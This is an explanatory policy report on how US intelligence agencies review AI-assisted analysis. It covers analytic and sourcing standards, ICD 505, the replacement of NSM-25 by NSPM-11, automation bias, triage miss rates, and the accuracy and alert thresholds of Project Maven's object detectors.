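# Human review of AI in intelligence analysis: what it requires and whether it scales

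## How intelligence analysis is reviewed, and where AI enters

Human review of AI in intelligence analysis means that analysts and their managers check what an AI system has selected, translated, recognised or written before officials act on it. Intelligence analysts turn raw information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats into written judgments for political leaders and military commanders. The raw information includes intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' reports and newspapers. Practitioners call the written judgments "finished intelligence" because someone has assessed and reviewed them before they go out.

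Intelligence agencies now use AI at several stages of analysis, and they promise that people remain responsible for the result. That promise depends on a system of review that predates the AI. The United States has published the main rules of its system, which serves as the model here.

### From collected material to finished intelligence

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in Washington must tell policymakers whether a foreign navy is about to move missile boats to a northern port. Thousands of possibly relevant cables, intercepts, images, and local news reports arrive in her queue. Sorting them so that a person sees some first and never sees others is called triage. Two of the items that get through are a phone call between port officials and a satellite picture. A linguist translates the call, and an imagery specialist notices in the picture that a pier has been enlarged. The analyst compares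 both with what she knows about the navy's habits and budget, decides what she thinks will happen, and writes a draft that cites its sources.

The analyst's manager checks the draft's argument and sourcing. Analysts in other agencies then review it in a step called coordination. They object to wording or conclusions, and sometimes insist on a different judgment, before the report goes to its readers. For formal assessments that several agencies issue together, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, normally controls drafting, coordination and review.

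The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this chain worked when there was too little time. The case predates today's language models, so it is a useful baseline. CIA Director John Ratcliffe, an appointee of Donald Trump, ordered the review, and it concentrated on the judgment that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Trump win, so its passages about motive call for caution. Its account of the schedule, the documents and who read them is more concrete. Such assessments can take months, but the main authors had less than a week to draft this one and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Most participants first saw the draft and the sensitive reporting behind it just before or during a single meeting, where they went through the text line by line. The National Intelligence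 Council received the final version hours before publication.

The CIA concluded that, under that pressure, reviewers probably focused on precise wording and sourcing rather than larger changes to the argument. One lead author was surprised at how few changes came back. The assessment drew on 173 agency reports and 74 open-source citations, and the CIA found much of the tradecraft behind it robust. But the CIA and the FBI had expressed "high confidence" in the "aspired" judgment, which rested mainly on one report, while the National Security Agency had expressed only "moderate" confidence. The 2025 review supported the lower level.

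### The analytic standards and the sourcing rules

Those confidence levels matter because analysts work to a written standard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets it in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page.

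Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and weigh alternative explanations. They must also show why the subject matters to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows, and use pictures or charts where they help.

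Analysts express likelihood in terms that correspond to seven probability bands, running from 1 to 99 per cent. "Likely" or "probable" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. For example, someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

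The companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source in the text or a judgment depends on one. The note gives the originator, the date, the classification, an identifier for retrieving the document and a few other details, and it should lead to the most original usable source. A "source descriptor" covers whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives or the chance of deception. In a crisis an agency may issue a report without full sourcing, but it must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

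Here is a sentence about the invented navy that fails:

> We have high confidence that the navy will likely base missile boats at the northern port, according to recent reports.

It mixes confidence with likelihood, and "recent reports" leads nowhere. A better version reads:

> The navy will probably base missile boats at the northern port by June. A port official with direct access to delivery schedules described fuel shipments for the boats on 3 March, and satellite images from 9 March show a longer pier.

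In the real report, an endnote would follow each date. The reader gets a likelihood with a defined range, can tell the judgment from the two reported facts, and learns why the official might know. The analyst would state how confident she is, and why, in a separate sentence, and the full report would consider other explanations for the longer pier.

A language model can write a convincing sentence about an intercepted phone call, with dates, whether or not the call took place, and a reviewer has to open the intercept to find out. ICD 206 defines a disseminated product as one that the issuing agency has "reviewed or validated", but neither directive sets how many endnotes a reviewer must open or how long a review must last. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard on citing open-source material that covers AI-generated reporting and AI services, including generative systems, according to Federal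 News Network. From such a citation, a reviewer can see that AI contributed to the text, but she still has to check the underlying document to learn whether the text is accurate.

### Four points where AI enters

CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, a think-tank brief about the analyst of 2020, listed uses of AI that were mostly still prospective at the time. Software would rank and summarise the incoming queue, help with translation, write routine updates on conflict zones and test an analyst's conclusions against contrary evidence. These uses, together with object recognition in imagery, fall at four points in the chain, and a reviewer sees different material at each.

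At triage she sees a ranked or filtered list. She can inspect anything on it, but it doesn't show what the software dropped.

When software recognizes objects in a picture, the reviewer sees boxes around them, each with a label and perhaps a score. She can look at the pixels under a box and disagree with the label. She can also find objects the software missed, provided she searches the whole picture and not just the boxes. Translation is harder to check. If she does not know the original language, she sees only fluent English, where a mistranslated verb reads as smoothly as a correct one. She needs a linguist, or at least the original text and someone to send it to.

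When AI is used for drafting, its output is the analysis itself. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, contrasts this with older tools that returned a score on a narrow task with a known accuracy. To find an error in a long, well-written synthesis, the paper argues, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. It calls the usual promise of saving labour while keeping oversight incoherent, because automation saves labour on such work only as far as people relax their oversight. That is too strong for some errors. A reviewer can check in a minute or two whether a cited report exists and contains the quoted figure, much faster than she could have written the paragraph. The argument holds much better for an omitted report or a neglected alternative explanation, because nothing on the page prompts her to look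 for it.

AI can also check a draft and give the reviewer a list of warnings, such as a claim without a source or a judgment that conflicts with an earlier one. She can evaluate each warning, but an empty list could mean either that the draft is sound or that the checker missed a problem. If the same model wrote and checked the draft, a gap in its knowledge could both cause an error and keep the check from catching it.

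### False alarms and missed items

One difficulty at triage is that analysts who review only the items software flags can't catch the relevant ones it misses. Suppose 10,000 items arrive, of which 100 are relevant, and the software flags 300, of which 80 are relevant. A careful analyst who reads all 300 discards the 220 false alarms and keeps the 80 relevant items. The other 20 relevant items, the false negatives, remain among the 9,700 that nobody opened.

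More generally, if the software flags a share *s* of the relevant items and the reviewer recognises a share *r* of those, together they identify a share *s × r* of the relevant items. Even a perfect reviewer, with an *r* of 1, cannot raise that share above *s*, which is 80 per cent here.

Her daily work gives her little warning of what the software misses. She can work out from the flagged items that 27 per cent were relevant, but to learn that the software caught 80 of the 100 relevant items, she would need to know about the 20 she never saw. Suppose she complains about the false alarms, and an engineer raises the threshold so that the software flags only 120 items, of which 60 are relevant. The tool seems to her to have improved, because half of her flags are now relevant and she has less than half as much to read, but it now misses 40 relevant items instead of 20.

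A missed item can put a report in breach of the ICD 203 standard on using all available sources, even if every sentence in the report is accurate and properly cited. An analyst at another agency who received the item by a different route may still raise it during coordination, but this safeguard is weaker if both agencies filter with the same software. Analysts also missed items before AI filtering. According to CSIS, the volume of incoming material had far outgrown what analysts could process by 2020. Relevant reports could therefore go unread without any filter. Software may miss fewer items than an overworked analyst with a keyword search, but someone has to read some of the discarded material to find out.

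### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

Officials often describe their safeguards as a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an action; and machine learning, where people's feedback helps train the model. This report uses the phrase only for cases where a person must approve or change an AI output before anyone uses it. With a human *on* the loop, the output is used without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene.

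*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of both approving every output and monitoring. Approving every output gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp outputs when volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed but relies on reviewers' vigilance, which fades.

An office can use both arrangements at once without noticing. In the navy example, the analyst approves each of the 300 flagged items before it enters her report, so she is in the loop for those. The software set aside the other 9,700 without her approval. She is at most on the loop for those, and only if she has both a way and a reason to check them.

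Even a reviewer who sees everything may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should lead one to reject it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is rational for reviewers to turn their attention elsewhere when their checks keep finding nothing. Reviewers may therefore check a more accurate drafting tool less attentively. A later section discusses the experiments needed to measure the size of this effect. A related problem is anchoring, in which a person who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. One remedy the paper discusses is to have reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the output, though this takes up much of the time the machine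 saved.

### A working test of meaningful oversight

The 2016 assessment suggests most of what a test of review should cover: time, access to evidence, skill, and the authority to change the result. Reviewers had less than two days, and many of them did not see the central report until the coordination meeting. The two senior leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia knew the subject well and wrote that the "aspired" judgment should be removed because it was weakly supported, but they lacked the authority to remove it and it stayed in.

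Oversight counts as meaningful here if the reviewer has the time, evidence, skill and authority to correct an output, and if someone has measured her detection rate, the share of errors present that she finds. Sterz and colleagues instead take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation and what to do about it. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing task may prevent. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly.

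| Part of the test | What the reviewer needs | Counterpart in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to open the sources and think | No separate condition; time pressure weakens epistemic access and causal power |
| Evidence | The material beneath the output, and a view of what the machine left out | Epistemic access |
| Skill | Knowledge of the subject, the language and the tool's usual errors | No separate condition; competence supports the others |
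| Authority | Power to change, delay or stop the output | Causal power |
| Measured detection | A known share of errors found under working conditions | None |

They leave out competence on purpose. A competent person knows what to do and can do it, so in their view the other conditions already cover most of what the word means. For an agency staffing a review desk, skill is still worth listing separately, because a manager can hire and train for it. Time is too, because it is the first thing to run short when output grows.

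The five-part test does not include self-control or fitting intentions. If a reviewer lacks either, the measured rate should reflect it, because a bored reviewer, or one whose boss rewards speed, will find fewer errors. But the rate will not reveal the cause, and the four conditions are better for diagnosing it. They also draw attention to a conflict of roles that is easy to overlook in intelligence work, where the first reviewer of a machine's draft is usually the analyst who asked for it and has a deadline to meet.

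In intelligence analysis, preselecting outputs can weaken oversight as well as aid it. Their list counts preselection as an aid because a reviewer with fewer cases can study each one she receives more closely. But if the tool is wrong about the cases it leaves out, she will miss items, as can happen with triage.

The account by Sterz and colleagues also bears on the promise that people remain responsible. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this account, a reviewer who could not see the sources, or had no real power to stop the report, would not be morally responsible for an error she let through, even if she had signed off on it. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility differ.

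The four conditions are deliberately vague about quantity. They require "sufficient" access and leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. Measured detection is meant to fill that gap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework with some of the same authors, comes closer to measured detection. It judges oversight by how much the oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and it notes that error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are. A reviewer may catch nearly every broken citation and hardly any missing alternatives, so a single overall detection rate could mislead. Measuring detection also requires errors whose location someone already knows. This usually means planting them, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

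Few people have tried to measure what share of the errors in a draft human reviewers catch. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in open-source intelligence, describes human oversight as the safeguard that the field proposes most often and evaluates least. ICD 203 requires every American intelligence agency to evaluate its products against the analytic standards and use the results in training. These evaluations could show how well finished reports are written and sourced, but not what share of the errors reviewers caught, because the evaluators start from the finished report. ICD 203 doesn't require agencies to measure that share. ODNI has since issued a separate directive on AI, ICD 505.

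## What United States rules require of the people who use AI

Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505) on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. It was the first directive on AI for all the American intelligence agencies. Its rules on risk rest on a presidential memorandum that Trump has since rescinded, so the agencies' obligations are now partly unclear.

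The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* have, since 2020, committed U.S. intelligence agencies to temper technological guidance with human judgment, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. An accompanying ethics framework advises staff who are deciding how to buy, build or use AI. Haines later made adherence to this guidance compulsory to protect privacy and civil liberties.

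### Responsibility for the result

Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as ICD 505, staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. They must understand and keep to the appropriate use of each tool, and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings "when appropriate".

If a language model drafts the report on the foreign navy's missile boats, the analyst who issues it is responsible for any intercept the model invents. Her agency must let her discard the draft or write her own, so a system that sent out reports nobody could stop would break the rule. But ODNI requires only that she be able to review the draft, so an agency may put her either in the loop or on the loop.

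Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. They may omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Those are the usual grounds for secrecy in intelligence work, so the exceptions could apply to many of the cases the rule covers. ODNI also does not define "substantially influenced." If AI did only the triage, it still shaped the analyst's conclusions, and agencies might differ on whether to label her report.

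Other provisions concern the AI systems. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and keep the results in a form that their own staff can verify. They must record each model in a central registry, tell users how to report faults, and respond to inaccurate outputs. They must also maintain data traceability between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". This requirement helps a reviewer most, because traceability lets her follow a sentence in a draft back to the intercept it is based on. Where relevant, agencies must also design their AI so that analysts can meet the standards in ICD 203 and ICD 206.

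Most of the directive does not cover free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. For example, the clauses on accountability and notice do not apply to an analyst who has a free chatbot summarise foreign newspapers. The risk rules still apply, and anything she publishes must meet the ordinary analytic standards.

### What ICD 505 leaves out

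ICD 505 sets no minimum time for a review, no number of reviewers for a given volume of output, and no share of errors that reviewers must find. An analyst in one office might spend a day opening every source behind a draft, while an analyst in another office, using the same drafting tool, gives each draft ten minutes and approves forty a day. Both offices can comply if the analysts can reject drafts and the agency audits the software. The tool's drafts contain the same errors in both offices, so an audit of the tool alone would not show how many errors get past each analyst.

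A directive that covers every agency can reasonably omit such numbers. A translated shipping schedule needs less checking than a judgment about a leader's intentions, so a fixed half-hour would be too long for the schedule and too short for the judgment. But ODNI could still have required each agency to measure its reviewers' detection rate on its own kinds of work and set a threshold to suit the task.

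ODNI's rules on skill are more specific but still general. Its chief AI officer and the official in charge of personnel policy must develop or identify the AI knowledge that different jobs need, and each agency head must ensure that staff have it.

### The 2024 framework and the ban on unlabelled AI reports

For detailed rules on risk, ICD 505 points to two documents that the Biden administration issued on 24 October 2024: National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and its companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework prohibited some uses of AI and attached conditions to others that it classed as "high-impact".

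One rule prohibited agencies from disseminating intelligence reports or analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they included a warning that made this clear to the reader. Officials could therefore send out a report that no person had written or checked, as long as they labelled it.

Agencies faced further conditions if the report was finished intelligence. They had to presume that using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating it was high-impact, and from April 2025 they had to follow minimum practices for any such use. Before relying on an automatic daily update on traffic at the northern port, for example, an agency would have had to write down the expected benefits and likely failures, test the system under realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It would also have had to train its operators in the tool's limits,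 assess them, take steps against automation bias, and make clear which people were accountable and when they should refer a problem upwards.

The compulsory warning and the presumption applied only to reports that rested solely on AI. If an analyst skimmed the update and changed one sentence, her agency could argue that neither applied. The AI output might still have counted as high-impact under a broader definition, which covered any output that formed a principal basis for a decision with significant risks to national security, but the agency itself judged whether a use met that definition. The duty in ICD 505 to disclose substantial influence is wider, and it suits a busy office better because the more likely danger there is a reviewer who barely reads the draft.

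The framework came close to requiring agencies to measure how often human reviewers catch errors. Agencies had to check regularly whether their safeguards were sufficient, which would seem to mean checking whether a reviewer catches errors when the safeguard is a human reviewer. But the Biden White House specified neither a method nor a pass mark. The framework used the phrase "in the loop" only for nuclear weapons, where agencies could not remove the human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them.

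An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a minimum practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Under ODNI's ICD 505, an agency must also normally report a waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days of issuing or renewing it. The agency does not need ODNI's approval first, so in a crisis it could drop the training against overreliance for a translation tool and tell ODNI three days later.

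### NSPM-11 moves accountability up the hierarchy

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, he ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, bring in advanced models from several suppliers, and ensure that no company could disable a system they depend on.

Under the heading of accountability, he made commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties and privacy, and for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, at every level of command. These obligations do not include accurate analysis. A separate provision on "assurance" comes closest, requiring AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action,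 which resembles having a human on the loop. The memorandum does not require a person to approve an output before use, or an agency to tell readers that AI produced it.

Placing responsibility on agency heads has an advantage, because they decide how many reviewers to hire, how many reports to issue and how soon. An analyst with forty drafts to review controls none of those things. But agency heads are too far from the drafts to know whether they are accurate unless someone measures the errors and reports the results. ICD 505 places responsibility on the staff who use AI and NSPM-11 places it on their leaders, but neither requires that the errors be measured.

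In NSPM-11, Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum for relevant staff and to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. Those methods could eventually include tests of people and AI systems working together, though he did not ask for such tests.

### Which rules apply now

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". He also ordered the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to produce a replacement policy on how agencies govern their use of AI in national security systems. He asked them to keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for AI outside national security. Their 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026.

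A week after signing NSPM-11, Trump ordered the committee re-established, with a chair from the National Security Council staff and members from ODNI, the Pentagon, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. No replacement policy was publicly known by late November 2026. One may exist out of public view, and Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11.

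The duties that ICD 505 places on staff probably still apply. Haines cited the National Security Act, an executive order on intelligence and a 2022 statute as her authority, and Trump did not name the directive among the documents he rescinded. ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026. Trump also told agencies to revise their policies after the new guidance came out, which suggests that existing policies stand until then. A lawyer could argue that ICD 505 is "associated guidance", because one of its stated aims is to advance NSM-25. That argument seems weaker, but ODNI could settle the matter by reissuing the directive.

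It is less certain that the minimum practices still apply. The 2024 framework was the companion to NSM-25, so "associated guidance" very likely refers to it. But ICD 505 required ODNI's chief AI officer to build a risk framework for the intelligence community that contained the same practices. They may survive if the officer had already written them into ODNI's own rules, but if those rules merely refer to the White House document, they point to a text the president has withdrawn. ODNI made a technical amendment to ICD 505 to reflect Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programmes and other matters, but kept the references to NSM-25.

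John Beieler, the intelligence community's AI chief, had hoped for more durable rules. He told The Washington Times (2024) that officials intended the coming directive to last no matter who was in charge.

An analyst looking for the rules online could easily be confused. A month after the rescission, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page still listed the 2024 framework. By 21 November the page was called *SI Ethics* and still listed the framework, now as the "SI Framework", because Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A web editor may have simply used search-and-replace, so the renamed entry is little evidence of the framework's legal force.

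Under ICD 505, an agency probably still has to tell readers how an AI-only report was made, unless one of the directive's exceptions applies. The outright ban on sending such a report without a warning has probably lapsed, unless ODNI kept it in its own rules.

### Did the old rules slow adoption?

The Trump administration says it changed the rules because the old ones held agencies back. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The old rules certainly imposed some burden, since assessments, tests, inventories and waiver reports all take staff time. But neither document names a delayed project or estimates the delay. For urgent work, the old rules already let agencies waive a practice that got in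 the way of critical operations. The complaint is more plausible for ordinary tools, where the paperwork might outweigh the benefit and no emergency would justify a waiver.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected that Trump had removed concrete protections and put little in their place. The protections it cited were the list of prohibited uses, the high-impact category and the minimum practices. It also objected that the memorandum referred to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. EPIC did not mention that Trump had ordered a replacement policy, but its complaint about missing detail is stronger now that the deadline has passed and no policy has been made public.

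Two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote separate, more favourable assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memo as an attempt to combine speed with safeguards while the government depends on AI built by private companies. He welcomes the plans for in-house testing but warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, because both administrations kept humans responsible, but he questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

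Horowitz is right about the principle, but EPIC's point matters more for the individual reviewer. The 2024 framework told agencies to train reviewers on the particular tool, guard against overreliance on it and check whether the safeguards worked. NSPM-11 has a general curriculum and demands controllable systems. The testing that Nguyen describes could improve the software, which would help reviewers, but it would not show whether they notice the remaining errors.

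### Congress, Europe and Britain

A president can rescind a memorandum with one sentence, so Nguyen wants Congress to write its main elements into law. So far, Congress has put much of its effort into promoting the adoption of AI. Section 6702 of the intelligence authorization act for 2023, amended a year later and now part of the U.S. Code (2022), provides for policies to "accelerate and increase" the use of AI in the intelligence community. Haines cited the same statute in ICD 505.

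The defence authorization act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many promote adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies for its use of AI. The act also created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials. The act matters for intelligence because the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery are both part of the Pentagon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January, so any move to turn review requirements into law may fall to new committee leaders.

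The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Article 2 excludes those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. This requirement limits what the agencies may collect but doesn't specify how carefully an analyst must check a model's analysis of it.

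### What happened to the Pentagon's principles

A survey of Pentagon AI projects gives some evidence of how officials treat nonbinding AI guidance. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some for processing surveillance or identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had at least begun to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

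Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI, and by February 2026 it had filled three. GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction.

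## Satellite imagery: Project Maven and products labelled machine-generated

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the part of the Pentagon that analyses satellite pictures, has about 16,000 staff and far more imagery than they can look at. It uses software to find ships, aircraft and vehicles in the imagery. Much of that software comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to direct analysts to the images most worth their time. In June 2025 NGA's director said the agency was also sending out intelligence products that no person had worked on.

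### How software finds a boat

To train an object detector, people first label pictures. A labeller draws a box round each missile boat and labels it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who became NGA's director in 2022, told Defense One (2024) that this step was the essence of machine learning for images. Engineers then run the pictures through a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which outputs its own boxes. A training procedure measures how far those boxes differ from the labeller's, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over thousands of pictures. The engineers test the trained network on labelled pictures they kept out of training.

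The finished detector draws boxes around objects in a new picture and gives each box an object type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone chooses a threshold, and the analyst sees only the boxes that score above it. A score of 0.78 can be read as a 78 per cent chance that the box is right only if engineers have checked that about 78 in every 100 boxes with that score are correct. Without that check, an analyst cannot use the score to justify the word "likely" in a report.

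Suppose the northern port from the earlier example holds five missile boats when a satellite passes. The detector gives them scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.66, 0.41 and 0.12. The last boat scores low because a net covers most of its hull. The detector also gives 0.78 to a barge, 0.52 to a crane, 0.33 to a pontoon and 0.24 to a ship's wake. Eleven patches of roof and water score between 0.1 and 0.2. An analyst needs 30 seconds to check each box.

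| Threshold | Boxes shown | Boats found | False alarms | Boats missed | Time to review 1,000 such pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33 hours |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50 hours |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 67 hours |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 167 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 reveals one more boat in each picture and adds 17 hours. Lowering it further to 0.2 adds another 17 hours and reveals no more boats. Finding the boat under the net takes 100 hours more.

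The number of analysts may determine the threshold in practice. If a team has 67 hours and its 1,000 pictures become 2,000, it can keep up by raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, but it then misses two in five boats instead of one in five. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on its programmes, forecasts that the volume of such data could triple within five to ten years.

Real objects can also be much harder to see than a boat at a pier. In *Transforming Terrain*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth warned that he was blurring the numbers and said that NGA looks for things that fill two hundred-thousandths of one per cent of the view. He told The Cipher Brief about two hundredths of one per cent. In a picture of 100 million pixels, the object would cover 20 pixels on the first figure and 20,000 on the second. If the smaller figure is anywhere near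 right, a reviewer who opens the box sees a smudge and has to judge it by its surroundings.

### Project Maven since 2017

Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the Maven team in 2017 and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, a former head of the project who is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of human watchers in a demonstration this year: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." The team sent its first detector, for drone video, to the Middle East in December 2017.

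Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. By 2020 the army was trying the software on satellite pictures. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers, who had only that one object to check, confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

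NGA took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023 and made it a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. The name now covers both NGA Maven, which produces the detectors for imagery and video, and Maven Smart System, a map display supplied by Palantir on which users see the detections alongside other data and plan operations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a possible target appears on the screen in a yellow box and that users can validate the software's label there.

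In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the display a programme of record too. He moved its oversight from NGA to Stanley's office and set an end-of-September deadline for the full transition, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). NGA still lists the detectors among its own programmes. To measure how often users catch a wrong box, the Pentagon would therefore probably need both NGA's knowledge of the detectors and Stanley's records of what users accepted.

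### How accurate the detectors are

A week into field trials, the first Maven detector identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In a comparison published by Bloomberg in February 2024 and summarised by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow.

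Other changes of scene had a similar effect. A 2026 book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, people in the Philippines walked in front of green jungle, whereas the Afghan background was dusty and yellow. Detectors depend on the examples used to train them, so this weakness will probably persist even as the percentages change. Engineers can reduce it once someone notices it. Probasco found that soldiers at one army exercise saw a detector get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

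If both Bloomberg figures are shares of the tanks present, they allow a rough estimate of how many tanks a person and the software would find together. Out of 100 tanks, Maven would flag 60. A reviewer who recognised 84 per cent of those would find about 50, or 25 in snow. She would find 84 if she looked at every picture without the software.

But nobody can look at every picture. If she opens half of them at random, she finds 42 tanks, fewer than with the software. On these assumptions, the software helps whenever she would otherwise open less than 60 per cent of the pictures, or less than 30 per cent in snow. In practice, the share an analyst can open is often tiny. In 2022 a Maxar executive told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from the company's satellites. At such volumes, even a detector that misses most tanks in snow is much better than none.

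This comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because analysts do not choose images at random. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that they usually watch the same places and know immediately when something is unusual. An office could therefore lose detections by taking analysts off sites they know well, even while gaining many more by using software to search areas nobody was watching.

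More recent claims are harder to assess. NGA says it has improved Maven's models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but it gives no percentage or test conditions. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported that the delay in running the detectors had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, and called speed the best measure of how good a year the agency was having. Maven's detectors have probably also become more accurate since 2024, so the Bloomberg figures are best treated as historical, but outsiders still cannot tell how the current detectors perform in snow.

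### Twenty staff and two thousand

Officials often cite an army exercise to show how Maven saves staff. Probasco reported in August 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which is widely seen as the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, whereas the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Whitworth repeated the comparison in his 2025 speech and said that the team had matched and even exceeded the old performance.

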